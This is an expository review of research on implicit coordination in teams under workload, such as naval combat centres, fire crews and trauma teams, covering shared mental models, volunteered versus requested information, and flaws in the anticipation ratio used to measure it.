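# Implicit coordination under stress in teams with a shared understanding

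## Implicit coordination and the cost of talking under pressure

Team members coordinate implicitly when they anticipate one another's needs and adjust their actions and messages to meet them, without being asked or discussing a plan. Explicit coordination means asking and answering questions, giving instructions and stating plans. Researchers who worked with military command teams drew this distinction in the late 1980s, and others have since applied it to airline cockpits, hospital emergency teams and fire crews. Their interest came mostly from the claim that good teams move from explicit towards implicit coordination as their workload increases.

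### The same fact, requested and volunteered

In a warship's combat information centre, a team watches the sensors, identifies nearby ships and aircraft, and decides what to do about them. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, describes a simulated centre with five watch stations. The identification supervisor usually follows ships, the tactical information coordinator follows aircraft, the anti-air warfare coordinator deals with aircraft that might attack, and the electronic warfare supervisor identifies radar and other emissions. All four report to the tactical action officer, who leads the team and has to judge what each ship or aircraft is, what it can do and what its crew intends.

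In one of Sperry's sample messages, the tactical action officer asks the anti-air warfare coordinator, "what is the speed of track 1234?" (A track is a numbered contact that the team is following.) The coordinator looks it up and answers, and the officer says "roger". The exchange takes three messages to convey one fact, and before asking, the officer also had to notice that the speed was missing, work out who would have it, and interrupt another task.

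The exchange is shorter if the coordinator knows what the officer is trying to decide. Say an aircraft has turned towards the ship and the officer may have to send it a warning, with the timing depending partly on its speed. The coordinator reports the speed straight away and the officer says "roger", without having to ask or wait for an answer. Sperry also has a sample of this kind, in which the identification supervisor tells the tactical action officer, unprompted, that "track 2341 is an Iranian F-4".

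The speed in the first version is requested information, or "pull". In the second it is volunteered information, or "push". The difference matters because exchanging messages takes time and mental effort away from the task, and Butchibabu (2016) counts both as communication overhead. Messages can also distract people outside the conversation. Members of Sperry's teams wore headsets with the team's own channel in one ear and the outside world in the other, so a question about track 1234 could take up the attention of someone who had not asked it and could not answer it.

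A coordinator who reads out every speed on the screen without being asked is not anticipating what others need, and the unneeded reports take up the channel just as questions do. This is why Sperry counts a message as implicit communication only if it is pertinent to the receiver's needs.

Implicit coordination does not have to involve speech. In *Coordination Processes in Work Teams*, Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues (2011) list four behaviours that belong to it: giving teammates relevant information or feedback unprompted, helping with their work unprompted, monitoring their progress and that of the task, and adjusting one's own behaviour to what they are likely to do. In their example, a firefighter unrolls a hose up a staircase and sees that the couplings could catch on the handrails. Without being asked or discussing it, the firefighter estimates how much hose the people nearest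 the fire will need and joins the lengths where they will not snag.

Definitions of implicit coordination are a little inconsistent. Rico and colleagues define it as coordination without direct communication, but the first item on their list is volunteered information, which is plainly communication. Zimmermann (2022), in *Teamwork in Acute Care Teams*, likewise treats a reduced need for talk, or its absence, as a defining feature. The definition that fits the combat information centre excludes requests and the discussion of plans but allows other speech. Otherwise it would exclude the coordinator's well-timed report, which is the standard example.

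### What the coordinator has to know

A mental model is the knowledge that lets someone describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. In this research, the system includes the team itself. Team members have a shared mental model when their knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other's roles is compatible, even if it is not identical. For example, the electronic warfare supervisor does not need to know everything the tactical action officer knows, only which signals would change the officer's mind.

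Some of this knowledge concerns the task, such as what an attacking aircraft usually does and when the rules of engagement call for a warning. The rest concerns teammates. *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure* quotes a description of it as a "common understanding of who is responsible for what task". In Sperry's teams, the tactical action officer could change those responsibilities. Some officers assigned ships to one subordinate and aircraft to another. Others divided the area in half by compass direction and assigned each subordinate everything in one half. A supervisor who had learned the job under one arrangement could easily send a timely report to the wrong person under the other.

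The team also needs a team situation model, a shared picture of what is happening now, because lasting knowledge of this sort does not include the fact that track 1234 has just turned. Rico and colleagues illustrate the difference with football. Over months, players learn about each other and about typical strategies. During a match they use this knowledge to recognise that today's opponents are attacking, which lets the defenders and midfielders predict which passes their forwards will need. *Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (2008) combined team situation models and implicit coordination in a single theoretical framework.

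Earlier writers did not separate the two so clearly. Sperry, for example, writes of a shared mental model "of the situation". But a team can have one without the other. A crew that has served together for years can lose track of which aircraft is which, while five strangers in front of one large display may agree about what is out there but have no idea who needs to hear it. Serfaty, Entin and Volpe, in a 1993 paper on how teams adapt to stress, held that implicit coordination requires mental models that are accurate as well as shared.

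### Workload, time pressure and stress

"Pressure" covers several conditions. Workload is the amount of work a task demands in the time available, and time pressure is the shortness of that time. They often rise together, because a closer deadline leaves less time for the same work, but one can be high while the other is low. One fast aircraft on a direct course gives a crew very little time but only one thing to think about, while thirty slow fishing boats create hours of work with no close deadline.

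Scientists define stress in different ways, as Weaver, Morgan and colleagues (1992) describe in *A Review of Potential Moderating Factors in the Stress-Performance Relationship*. Some define it by the body's physical and hormonal response to demands, some as a person's judgement that the demands exceed the resources for meeting them, and some by a drop in performance. Others combine all three. If stress depends on judgement, the same crowded screen can stress a novice but not a veteran. Different stressors can also have opposite effects on performance. Weaver and colleagues cite a summary of earlier findings in which fatigue and sleep loss tended to harm performance while incentives tended to improve it.

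Team experiments often vary the workload and call it stress. In the scenarios that Sperry analysed, "high stress" meant more contacts on the screen. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, examined data from the same experiment and found no conclusive evidence that the high-stress scenarios affected the teams' performance. If stress is defined by a drop in performance, the experiment did not show any. "Workload" is the safer term for what such studies vary, and their results may not apply to people who are frightened or short of sleep.

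### Where the idea came from

The idea began with research on distributed decision teams, whose members each hold some of the information or resources and have to coordinate from separate positions. In 1989 David Kleinman and Daniel Serfaty published an experiment in which pairs of people allocated resources at a slow, moderate or fast tempo. At the fast tempo, partners communicated less and made fewer requests, but they sent each other more resources without being asked, and their performance stayed level. Kleinman and Serfaty called this implicit coordination and suggested that each partner used a mental model of the other to predict their needs.

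A year later, Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, drew from six years of experiments the general hypothesis that teams coordinate explicitly when workload is low and shift to implicit coordination as it rises. If workload keeps rising, they hypothesized, teams fall back on plans they scripted beforehand and, where there is a hierarchy, on the leader's direction. The popular version of the hypothesis leaves out this last stage. The abstract of a National Science Foundation (1989) research grant to the University of Connecticut describes much the same progression, from explicit coordination at low workload to implicit coordination at moderate workload and advance planning at high workload. On this early account, implicit coordination suits a team that is busy but not yet overloaded.

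Research on shared knowledge was developing at the same time. *Analysis of Team Communications* (Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple, 1999) summarises Orasanu's 1990 paper on airline crews, which described crews that used talk to build a shared model of an unfamiliar problem. Crews may therefore need to talk a good deal to build the understanding that later lets them talk less. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse published their account of shared mental models in 1993, and Rico and colleagues cite it for both the concept of implicit coordination and the knowledge underlying it.

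Much of the early testing took place under a US Navy programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. That incident and an earlier one involving the USS Stark turned the Navy's attention to how people decide under stress. Green writes that earlier programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. The new programme also studied the decisions themselves, how stress affected them, and ways to train and support the people who make them. Alphatech, the company where Serfaty worked, ran experiments for the programme, including one that trained officers in implicit coordination.

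The Vincennes incident is a founding case for the theory that teams under stress can coordinate by saying less, but it fits that theory poorly. According to Sperry, the anti-air warfare officer told the captain that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker would. The officer was passing on word from subordinates and had not checked it, though a glance at the console would have shown the aircraft climbing. A crew that coordinated by anticipation alone could have delivered the same false report sooner.

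### Fewer messages, and different ones

Serfaty, Entin and Volpe (1993) found that teams that maintained their performance and kept errors low under stress changed what they sent, offering markedly more unsolicited information and help. The paper is usually cited as evidence that implicit coordination means a different mix of messages as well as fewer of them.

Some invented figures show why the mix of messages matters. In ten calm minutes, a team makes 20 requests, gives 20 answers and volunteers 10 reports, for 50 messages in all. Then the workload rises, and in the next ten minutes the team makes 5 requests, gives 5 answers and volunteers 20 reports. Its total falls to 30, but its volunteered reports double. A second team starts from the same 50 messages and cuts back on every kind, to 12 requests, 12 answers and 6 volunteered reports. Its total is also 30, but its members now tell each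 other less of what they need to know. Because the total doesn't show this difference, researchers compare information sent with requests made, usually as an "anticipation ratio".

### Three claims in one finding

On MINDWORKS, a podcast on which Serfaty interviews other researchers, one speaker says that good teams "didn't talk as much as poor teams" because their members knew each other's roles. Butchibabu, summarizing earlier work more carefully, reports that as time pressure increases, people who shift to implicit coordination finish tasks faster than people who coordinate explicitly, and that under heavy workload, more implicit coordination is associated with fewer errors.

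Statements like these combine three claims: that high workload reduces requests, that shared understanding makes the reduction possible, and that performance holds up as a result. One can be true without the next. People may stop asking because they have no time or are focused on their own screens, neither of which involves anticipating a teammate's needs.

Shared understanding is especially easy to assume. Sperry takes volunteered information to show that a team has shared mental models, which may be a fair guess. But researchers who infer the models from the messages cannot then use the same messages as evidence that the models caused them. They have to find out separately what the members know.

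A link between implicit coordination and fewer errors might only mean that skilled people coordinate implicitly more often and also make fewer errors. Zimmermann's review of research on implicit coordination across many kinds of team notes that the results are not always conclusive. The three claims need to be tested separately.

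## How anticipating a need replaces a request

A request becomes unnecessary when one team member notices a sign that a teammate is about to need something, works out what it is, and supplies it in time. The teammate must also notice the help and know what to do with it. Any of these steps can fail on its own, and the team's shared mental model helps prevent only some of these failures, although researchers tend to credit it for the whole sequence.

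### Ten feet of hose

*It's a Team Sport* (Brennan, 2009) gives an example from firefighting. Tom crawls into a burning house with the nozzle, able to see only in the two or three inches above the floor because of the smoke. Bill stays just inside the front door and feeds him the hose. Bill can hear the nozzle open and close as Tom checks the heat of the ceiling and sweeps the floor ahead. After dozens of fires together, Bill knows that Tom moves four or five feet at a time. Whenever he feels Tom advance, he feeds in another ten feet of hose, so Tom never has to shout for it.

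Bill hears a sound and feels a tug. From these, and from what he knows about Tom, he infers that Tom will soon run short of hose. He sends more, and he can feel from the next tug whether it was enough.

In *Team Implicit Coordination Processes*, Rico and colleagues modelled how team members' knowledge leads to this kind of behaviour. Rico and colleagues explained three years later that the model has two components. Anticipation is the expectations members form about the task and about what others will do and need. Dynamic adjustment is the actions they take to keep adapting to one another. Bill is anticipating when he believes Tom is about to run short, and adjusting when he feeds the hose.

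The team situation model connects these two components to the crew's experience. Bill uses his lasting knowledge of Tom's habits to interpret what he hears and feels, which lets him keep track of where Tom is. A recruit in the same doorway could hear the same nozzle without knowing that the sound meant anything.

Rico and colleagues argue that behaviour also shapes knowledge, because teams refine their mental models as they see which ways of coordinating lead to which results. Time spent together should therefore help. Teams whose members have very different expertise find it harder to form a common picture, so Rico and colleagues expect them to go on talking more.

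### What can go wrong

Team members can anticipate a need only if they notice a sign of it. Zimmermann, drawing on psychological theories of action, calls the information that sets off an action a signal, and holds that experts recognise signals better because they have a good "signal inventory", a stock of signs whose meaning they know. An experienced doctor hears a certain breathing sound and quickly starts the right treatment, while a student may notice nothing unusual. Which signals people notice also depends on where they are. An incident commander, who directs the crews from a distance, can see smoke leaving the roof but can't feel the heat of a wall inside. If nobody notices the signal, the person in need has to ask. This does little harm as long as that person realises that something is missing, but it does more in a team whose members have got used to receiving things unasked and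 take silence to mean that there is nothing to report.

A wrong inference is usually worse than a missed cue, because someone acts on it. The Fire Engineering article *Can You Hear Me Now?* gives an eyewitness account of a well-motivated crew venting the wrong roof (opening it to let out heat and smoke). The article blames poor communication for this and other errors, such as filling a hose with water too soon and breaking windows at the wrong time. All of these actions are useful at a fire, and a crew that takes them unasked at the right moment is a good example of implicit coordination.

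Knowledge can also go out of date. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019) presents a theory that a change in the task may leave the team's mental model a poor fit for the situation. Suppose Tom finds a hole in the floor and starts to back out. Bill feels the hose move, thinks Tom is advancing again, and feeds ten more feet of hose into Tom's path out. Bill and Tom may still share a model of the job, but that model is for advancing and doesn't fit a retreat.

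A team member who correctly anticipates a teammate's need may still not act on it. According to Hoeft's *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams* (2006), members are more likely to try when they want to improve the team's performance, believe they can do something useful, and believe the teammate will interpret their action correctly. A junior nurse might see exactly what the surgeon will need next but hold back, unsure that the surgeon will interpret the action correctly.

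Hoeft's definition also gives the receiver a larger role than most do. Under it, implicit coordination succeeds only if the second member recognises what the first has done, interprets it correctly and uses it, and the team works better as a result; otherwise it is only an attempt. Hoeft requires this partly to distinguish implicit coordination from "backup behaviour", in which one member simply helps another.

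A research brief on radio communication from NRFSN, a fire-science network, criticises the model that instructors use to teach firefighters about radio. The model treats communication as transmission, assuming that the meaning lies entirely with the sender and that the receiver always understands it perfectly. Volunteered messages are especially hard for the receiver to interpret. A tactical action officer who asks for the speed of track 1234 already knows what the answer is for, but if the coordinator reports it unasked, the officer has to work out why the coordinator thought it worth reporting, possibly while thinking about another aircraft.

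Team members then have to check whether they anticipated the need correctly. Bill gets his feedback through the hose, but the coordinator who volunteers a speed gets only a "roger", which shows only that the message arrived. Hoeft suggests that a similar reply, a bare "O.K.", may be "the nice person's non-response". If senders never learn which of their messages were useful, they can't improve their guesses. Working together for a long time may not help. Rico and colleagues expect members of long-standing teams to put less effort into reviewing what they did, because they have become complacent or because their old prejudices about each other's contributions have hardened.

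### Coordinating without speech

One of the 31 studies in Zimmermann's review is Xiao's work on trauma resuscitation and anaesthesia, which drew on 120 cases. Xiao described four ways in which members of trauma teams coordinated without speaking. They followed the protocol, which already laid down what came next. They watched the leader and took their cue from what the leader was doing. They anticipated what a colleague would need. They also monitored one another's activity and fitted their own work to its progress. (Xiao found breakdowns as well, when people kept quiet about things that their colleagues needed to hear.)

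These four ways differ in how much people need to know about each other. A nurse who hands over a tube because it comes next in the protocol needs to know the protocol, and could do the same in a team of strangers. A nurse who sees the leader turn towards the patient's chest and moves the equipment out of the way needs to notice the movement and have some medical training. Only anticipation in the narrow sense requires predicting what a particular colleague will need before that colleague has shown any sign of needing it.

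Researchers disagree about whether following a protocol counts as implicit coordination. Hoeft excluded tasks in which people follow a detailed checklist, such as handling hazardous materials or firing nuclear missiles, because a member who passes something along may only be carrying out the next item. That seems right if the aim is to study anticipation. By the same reasoning, a trauma team that works quietly may be following a protocol, so its silence is weak evidence that members are predicting each other's needs. Hoeft acknowledges that a member who sees that a colleague is overloaded and decides not to pass on more work is also coordinating implicitly, but left such cases out of the experiment because observers have great difficulty telling a deliberate omission from an ordinary one.

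Firefighters can also draw on what they overhear. In a 2007 study, Zachary Toups and Andruid Kerne interviewed six firefighters with 11 to 31 years of experience and watched 38 students fight three practice fires. They concluded, as quoted by Brennan, that firefighters coordinate implicitly through "complementary communication modalities, well-defined roles, and shared experience histories". Crews talk face to face when they can and by radio when they have to split up.

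All the crews share one radio channel, so when one reports to the incident commander, the others learn the same thing without asking. Toups, Kerne and colleagues point out in *Emergent Team Coordination* that firefighters also listen for the sounds behind the voice, which give them some idea of conditions where the speaker is standing. Brennan describes how a crew searching the floor above a fire can learn from sound without a radio. It hears water strike the ceiling below, understands that another crew is cooling the room, and carries on without waiting for an officer's permission.

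This arrangement works only if people use the channel sparingly. *The Team Coordination Game* (Toups, Kerne and Hamilton, 2011) reports that the radios cannot send and receive at the same time, and that if two people transmit together, everyone usually loses both messages. Listening also adds to the communication overhead. MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004), whose account Toups and colleagues rely on, count the equipment's capacity, people's time and their mental effort as part of this overhead.

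Some sports scientists doubt that shared knowledge explains much of this. Silva, Garganta and colleagues (2013), in *Shared Knowledge or Shared Affordances?*, ask how several players could revise their separate mental schemas together during a game, and how long that would take. They explain coordination instead through affordances, the opportunities for action that people perceive directly in their surroundings. This could explain Bill's case, since he may have no mental model of Tom and may simply have learned to feed hose when it pulls. The objection is weaker for the coordinator in the combat information centre, who has to know that the officer is deciding whether to send a warning, even though nothing on the coordinator's own screen shows this.

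### When two words do the work of many

A very short message falls between silence and a full instruction. One study in Zimmermann's thesis follows newly formed medical teams as they repeatedly face the same simulated emergency. Zimmermann counted their words, their messages, the words in each message, and the tasks they coordinated without speaking, and also measured how ambiguous their messages were.

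The reasoning behind these measures comes from research on conversation. Two people have common ground to the extent that they share knowledge and beliefs and can take this for granted when they speak. They have to keep updating it as they talk. The more common ground they have, the more they can convey in a few words, a process psychologists call chunking.

An example of such a condensed message is "ventricular fibrillation", which means that the lower chambers of the heart are quivering and no longer pumping blood. When a trained team hears these words, one person charges the defibrillator, the others stand clear for the shock, and someone immediately resumes chest compressions afterward. Nobody has to ask what to do or give an order for each step. An outsider would learn little more than that something is wrong with the patient's heart.

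Condensed messages combine explicit and implicit coordination. The doctor who calls out the rhythm is communicating, and may even intend it as an instruction, but everything the listeners add stays implicit. Someone counting messages would count one short announcement and miss the half-dozen instructions it replaced.

Whether a newcomer can use a team's common ground depends on where it comes from. Doctors and nurses learn what follows "ventricular fibrillation" in training, so an ad hoc team can use the phrase within a minute of meeting. Bill's ten feet of hose depends on Tom's personal habits, which a replacement for Bill would have to learn or ask about. Short messages are also risky when not everyone in the group shares the common ground. A listener who misunderstands a full instruction can often tell that part of it makes no sense, but someone who doesn't know what "ventricular fibrillation"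 calls for can't tell what the speaker left out.

### When volunteering saves messages

A simple count shows how accurately team members must anticipate each other's needs to send fewer messages. The figures are invented for illustration, and the count leaves out acknowledgements at first.

A requested item costs two messages, the question and the answer. Let *r* be the share of needs that teammates meet by volunteering, and let *p* be the share of volunteered messages that the receiver actually wants. If *p* is 0.5, senders volunteer two messages for every one that meets a need. In general they send 1/*p* messages for each need met in this way. The remaining needs, a share of 1 − *r*, still cost two messages each, so the average cost per need is

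*r*/*p* + 2(1 − *r*).

When the team requests everything, the communication load is 2. Volunteering information reduces the load if *r*/*p* is less than 2*r*, which is true whenever *p* is greater than one half. The share of needs that the team tries to anticipate cancels out, so it affects only how much the team saves or wastes.

Take a team with 100 needs that meets 70 of them by volunteering:

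| Share of volunteered messages that are wanted | Volunteered messages | Questions and answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87.5 | 60 | 147.5 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 175 | 60 | 235 |
| No volunteering | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The team at 0.8 has reduced its traffic by about a quarter, while the team at 0.4 has increased its traffic by more than a sixth. An observer who counted only questions would think the two teams equally good at anticipating, because both have cut their questions from 100 to 30.

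Acknowledgements raise the share of volunteered messages, *p*, that must be wanted for volunteering to reduce traffic. If the receiver acknowledges every item with "roger", a requested item takes three messages and a volunteered one takes two, whether or not anybody wanted it. Volunteering then saves messages only if *p* exceeds two thirds. A team in which 60 per cent of volunteered messages are wanted would save messages by volunteering without acknowledgements, but would send more if each item had to be acknowledged.

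The count leaves out waiting time, which would favour volunteering because an officer who already has the speed can decide at once. It also leaves out interruptions. Their effect on the comparison is less clear, because a question interrupts the person who has to answer it, while a volunteered message interrupts the person who receives it, perhaps at a worse moment. The count treats every message as meeting one need at most, although a report on a shared radio channel may meet five. It also leaves out help that takes no message, such as Bill's.

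The most serious omission is that people can request only what they know they lack. If the tactical action officer hasn't seen that track 1234 has turned towards the ship, the officer won't ask about it, and a team that relied on requests would record no messages and no harm. A volunteered warning adds to the traffic but may be the most valuable message of the day. A team could therefore sensibly accept a *p* well below one half for reports of danger, while requiring a much higher one for routine reports.

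### Whose knowledge predicts volunteering

If shared knowledge makes anticipation possible, teams that share more of it should offer more without being asked, but this has been hard to show. Hoeft notes that Stout and colleagues (1999) and Waller and colleagues (2004) measured both shared mental models and the kinds of communication thought to depend on them, and neither group found a significant relationship. In *Exploring The Role Of Shared Mental Models For Implicit Coordination In Teams*, Hoeft, Jentsch and Smith-Jentsch (2005) also asked whether members must know that they share a model in order to use it.

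In the 2006 dissertation, Hoeft addressed both problems with an experiment on 60 pairs of students. Each pair planned reconnaissance routes for one unmanned aircraft and one unmanned ground vehicle. The partner in charge of the aircraft had weather information, and the partner in charge of the ground vehicle had terrain information. A partition separated them, and they communicated by typing messages and drawing on a shared map.

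Hoeft gave both partners the same training in some pairs and different versions in others. For instance, one version taught students to consider using both vehicles first, and the other taught them to start with just one. Hoeft also told some pairs that their training was the same and others that it was different, whether or not this was true, so half of the conditions misled the partners about how much they shared.

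Hoeft's coding traced each piece of volunteered information through to its use. In one session, the partner with the ground vehicle wrote, unprompted, that the vehicle could not go to a place called Torso, and that another place, Hand, needed only a quick check, which would suit the aircraft better. The other partner acknowledged the message, asked whether this meant flying to Hand, Neck and Torso, and then drew the routes. Hoeft classed these responses as acknowledgement, synthesis and action.

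Students with better mental models volunteered more information. Hoeft scored the quality of a model by how closely the student's answers followed the strategies in that student's own training, so two partners with conflicting training could both score well. Teams with a higher average score exchanged more of the information that mattered for the routes. Neither the overlap in the partners' training nor what Hoeft had told them about it predicted how much they volunteered.

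This fits the step-by-step account. To realise that a piece of terrain information matters, the partner with the ground vehicle mainly has to understand route planning. Knowing what the other partner is thinking helps, but someone who knows the job well can often guess what anyone doing it would need. Shared understanding should matter more at the receiving end, and Hoeft had predicted that it would produce more responses. Instead, pairs with the same training gave fewer acknowledgements than pairs with different training, and the two groups did not differ significantly in synthesis or action.

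The finding about quality is tentative. Quality accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in volunteering, and the result came from a supplementary analysis after Hoeft's main prediction about volunteering had failed. The analysis also treated partners as independent cases, although each was reacting to the other. Finally, Hoeft measured quality rather than assigning it, so more conscientious students may have both learned their training better and typed more.

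The pairs who talked most were those who had been misled about whether their training matched. This was the most surprising result, because Hoeft had expected the most responses from partners who shared a model and believed that they did. Partners with different training who thought it was the same, and partners with the same training who thought it was different, thought aloud more, discussed options more and sought each other's agreement more before they acted. They also exchanged more information, or more important information. Hoeft suggests that they sensed a mismatch and talked to resolve it, and that some discovered gaps they had to fill while others found they had more in common than they had thought.

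So the pairs who wrongly believed that they had the same training talked more, whereas one might fear that a team that overrates its shared understanding would talk too little. But they had time to talk. The scenarios had no time limit, students rated the workload of the harder one as moderate, and exchanging information was the main task. A crew with thirty seconds to decide might not notice the mismatch, or might not have time to resolve it. It is also unclear whether the extra talk helped. Hoeft's teamwork score added up the importance of everything the partners discussed, so it rose when they discussed more, and Hoeft did not score the routes themselves.

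The experiment was a weak test of the partners' beliefs because those beliefs varied little. Even students who had heard that their training differed tended to think that they and their partner understood the task alike. The most common answer to every question about shared understanding was a 4 or a 5 on a six-point scale. Hoeft connects this with Nickerson's earlier argument that people who know little about someone use their own knowledge as a first guess at what that person knows.

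After working together in both scenarios, the students rated their shared understanding higher on all seven questions than they had before, but their answers about which strategies to use had not measurably changed.

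## How researchers measure the shift

Most researchers record what team members say and do, because people can misjudge how well they understand each other, as Hoeft's students seem to have done. In Zimmermann's review, 22 of the 31 studies used observations of behaviour.

### Coding what people say

Observers divide a recording or transcript into short units, usually single messages, and code each one. Sperling (2005), in *Information Distribution in Complex Systems to Improve Team Performance*, reproduces a scheme that Elliot and Eileen Entin published in 2001. Its main codes are requests, transfers and acknowledgements. Requests and transfers can concern information, action or coordination. Coders count each type per minute so that they can compare missions of different lengths.

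Under this scheme, the tactical action officer's question about the speed of track 1234 is an information request, the coordinator's answer is an information transfer, and "roger" is an acknowledgement. If the coordinator reports the speed without being asked, that is also a transfer. The scheme has no separate code for volunteered information, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing transfers with requests.

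Some coders also note who is speaking to whom. Saville, Spain and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Squad Communication Behaviors during a Field-Training Exercise*, studied six US Army squads on a 45-minute mission in a mock village. They transcribed 6,427 utterances by the leaders and coded 3,745 of them with 18 labels, some of which showed whether information was going up or down the chain of command.

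Other researchers code volunteered information separately. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed the pairs of staff who decide when to send critical care teams to emergencies in Wales. They noted whether one colleague asked the other for an update, gave one in answer, or gave one unprompted. They put short replies such as "yes" in a separate category because these were so common that they would have inflated the other counts. Counting every "yes" as a transfer, for example, would have raised the ratio of transfers to requests.

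### The anticipation ratio

The anticipation ratio is usually the number of transfers divided by the number of requests. Suppose a team makes 40 requests and 60 transfers in ten calm minutes, for a ratio of 1.5. If every request gets exactly one answer, 40 of the transfers are answers and the other 20 are volunteered. Then the workload rises, and in the next ten minutes the team makes 10 requests and 30 transfers. The ratio doubles to 3.0, but the number of volunteered transfers is still 20, because 10 of the 30 are answers.

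If a team makes *R* requests, answers them all and volunteers *V* messages, the ratio is (*R* + *V*)/*R*, or 1 + *V*/*R*. It goes up when members volunteer more or ask less, so it can go up even while they volunteer less. A team with 3 requests and 15 transfers has a ratio of 5.0 but has volunteered only 12 messages.

Researchers also use the same name for different calculations. Butchibabu divides all communications, including the requests themselves, by requests. According to Zimmermann, Serfaty, Entin and Johnston divided transfers by the sum of transfers and requests in 1998. Zimmermann also describes the ratio in a study of nuclear control room crews as unsolicited information over solicited information. Leaving out acknowledgements, the four formulas give these results for the example:

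| Formula | Calm period | Busy period | If nobody volunteers anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers ÷ requests | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| All messages ÷ requests | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Transfers ÷ (transfers + requests) | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Volunteered messages ÷ answers | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

Under Butchibabu's formula, a team that answers every question and volunteers nothing scores 2. Butchibabu is therefore mistaken in taking any score above 1 to mean that members volunteered more information than they requested. The score would have to pass 3 before volunteered messages outnumbered requested ones, or 2 if it were calculated as transfers divided by requests. The team in the example scored 1.5 in the calm period, when it volunteered only half as many messages as it requested.

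A single ratio for the whole team can hide who is anticipating whose needs, so Entin and Serfaty also calculated it for one direction at a time, dividing the information sent to a person by the requests that person made. Zimmermann reports that in their 1999 study of naval teams, before any training, subordinates sent the tactical action officer 1.58 pieces of information for each request the officer made, while the officer sent them 4.14 for each request they made. If each request got one answer, answers made up about 63 per cent of what the officer received but only about 24 per cent of what the officer sent. The ratio from subordinates to leader matters most for the claim that teams under pressure give their leader information before being asked, because the leader has to make the decisions.

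### Why the ratio might rise

Members may ask less because their teammates already supply what they need, because they are too busy to ask and go without, or because fewer tasks are left to discuss. Zimmermann gives the example of a team resuscitating a patient, whose members stop talking about fetching the defibrillator once somebody has fetched it. Requests fall even though nobody has begun to anticipate anything. The team in the worked example could have reached its 3.0 in any of these ways.

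A higher ratio of transfers to requests sometimes does reflect more volunteering. Wilson and colleagues observed pairs of dispatchers. In the busiest hour of one shift, the pair sought 11 updates from each other, gave 14 in answer and volunteered 4, a ratio of 1.6. In the busiest hour of another shift, the pair sought 2, gave 2 in answer and volunteered 20, a ratio of 11. Coding answers and volunteered updates separately was still useful, because subtracting requests from transfers would suggest that the first pair volunteered 7 updates rather than 4, presumably because some questions drew more than one answer. One very experienced dispatcher worked both shifts, so the ratio describes how particular people work together, not one person's skill.

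A higher ratio can also go with failure. *Emergence* (2025) reports simulations in which a leader AI agent sent instructions to a follower agent. The leader sent about 25 instructions per episode whether the pair succeeded or failed, but the follower asked for help 2.00 times per successful episode and 0.99 times per failed one. Dividing instructions by requests for help gives about 12.5 for the successes and 25 for the failures. The paper attributes this to followers in the failed episodes not recognising that they had departed from the plan, so they kept trying to carry out instructions that were impossible from where they were. Instructions are not quite the same as volunteered information, but a human team whose members do not know what they are missing would have a misleadingly high ratio for the same reason.

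Saville and colleagues found a very strong correlation (0.93) between the squads' anticipation ratios and expert observers' scores, but there were only six squads. The scores also came partly from a checklist of whether squad members had exchanged information, so the ratio and the score may have measured some of the same behaviour. The three higher-scoring squads had an average ratio of 2.73, against 2.36 for the other three, but this difference was not statistically significant.

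Counting transfers alone would not solve the problem, because some transfers are answers to requests. After simulated enemy fire, the lower-scoring squads passed information up the chain of command 3.75 times a minute, compared with 1.28 before. But requests to subordinates also rose, from 1.03 to 3.48 a minute. If each request got one answer, subordinates volunteered about 0.25 messages a minute before the attack and hardly more after it. Subtracting requests from transfers in the same way for the higher-scoring squads gives a rise from about 0.3 to 2.3. These figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about good squads, because each group had only three squads and the groups did not differ significantly in how either count changed.

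### Questionnaires, unrequested help and silence

Questionnaires avoid the work of coding and can cover months of teamwork. Some of those in Zimmermann's review include direct questions about whether teammates provide information without being asked. Others include questions about training or knowledge that may make anticipation possible. A study of companies and their clients measured implicit coordination partly by asking whether staff had received special training for a particular client, and a study of student teams asked whether members knew their teammates' skills. Researchers who treat training and knowledge as measures of implicit coordination can't then test whether they lead to it.

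Observers can instead count help and information that nobody requested. Six of the twelve categories in Kolbe and colleagues' Co-ACT scheme for acute care teams, which Zimmermann also describes, are implicit, including unrequested information, assistance and monitoring. This is more direct than a ratio, but some categories are vague. For example, a doctor who keeps looking at the patient's monitor may be checking whether a shock worked or may not know what to do next.

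Researchers could also describe the same team's coordination as mainly explicit or mainly implicit, depending on whether they count acts of coordination or time them. In research on anaesthesia and cockpit crews, explicit acts outnumbered implicit ones, but implicit coordination took up more of the time.

Silence is hard to interpret because people are silent when they coordinate smoothly, when they are confused and when they have nothing to do. One group that studied cockpit and anaesthesia crews checked what was happening before deciding whether a silence counted as implicit coordination.

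In Zimmermann's study of newly formed medical teams, 35 groups of three students repeatedly used a defibrillator on two simulated patients. The task was the same each time, so a drop in talk was unlikely to mean that there was less to do. With practice, the groups used fewer words and messages, and they coordinated more of the steps without speaking. Their messages also became shorter, although not significantly during the second patient's treatment. Steps that needed several team members' attention at once took more explicit coordination than steps they could carry out in parallel.

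This is good evidence that groups talk less with practice, but it does not show that a higher workload makes them talk less, which is the claim researchers usually use the anticipation ratio to test.

### Movement and timing

Researchers can measure implicit coordination by tracking where people go, without analysing any talk. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez, 2025) studied 34 teams of four people who could not communicate during an online search-and-rescue game. Each team had two medics and two engineers. Players saw only the part of the map within five squares of them, plus icons showing where their teammates were. Medics could rescue seriously injured victims only after an engineer had cleared the rubble, and critically injured victims only with an engineer beside them. The critically injured had to be rescued within the first three minutes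 of a five-minute mission.

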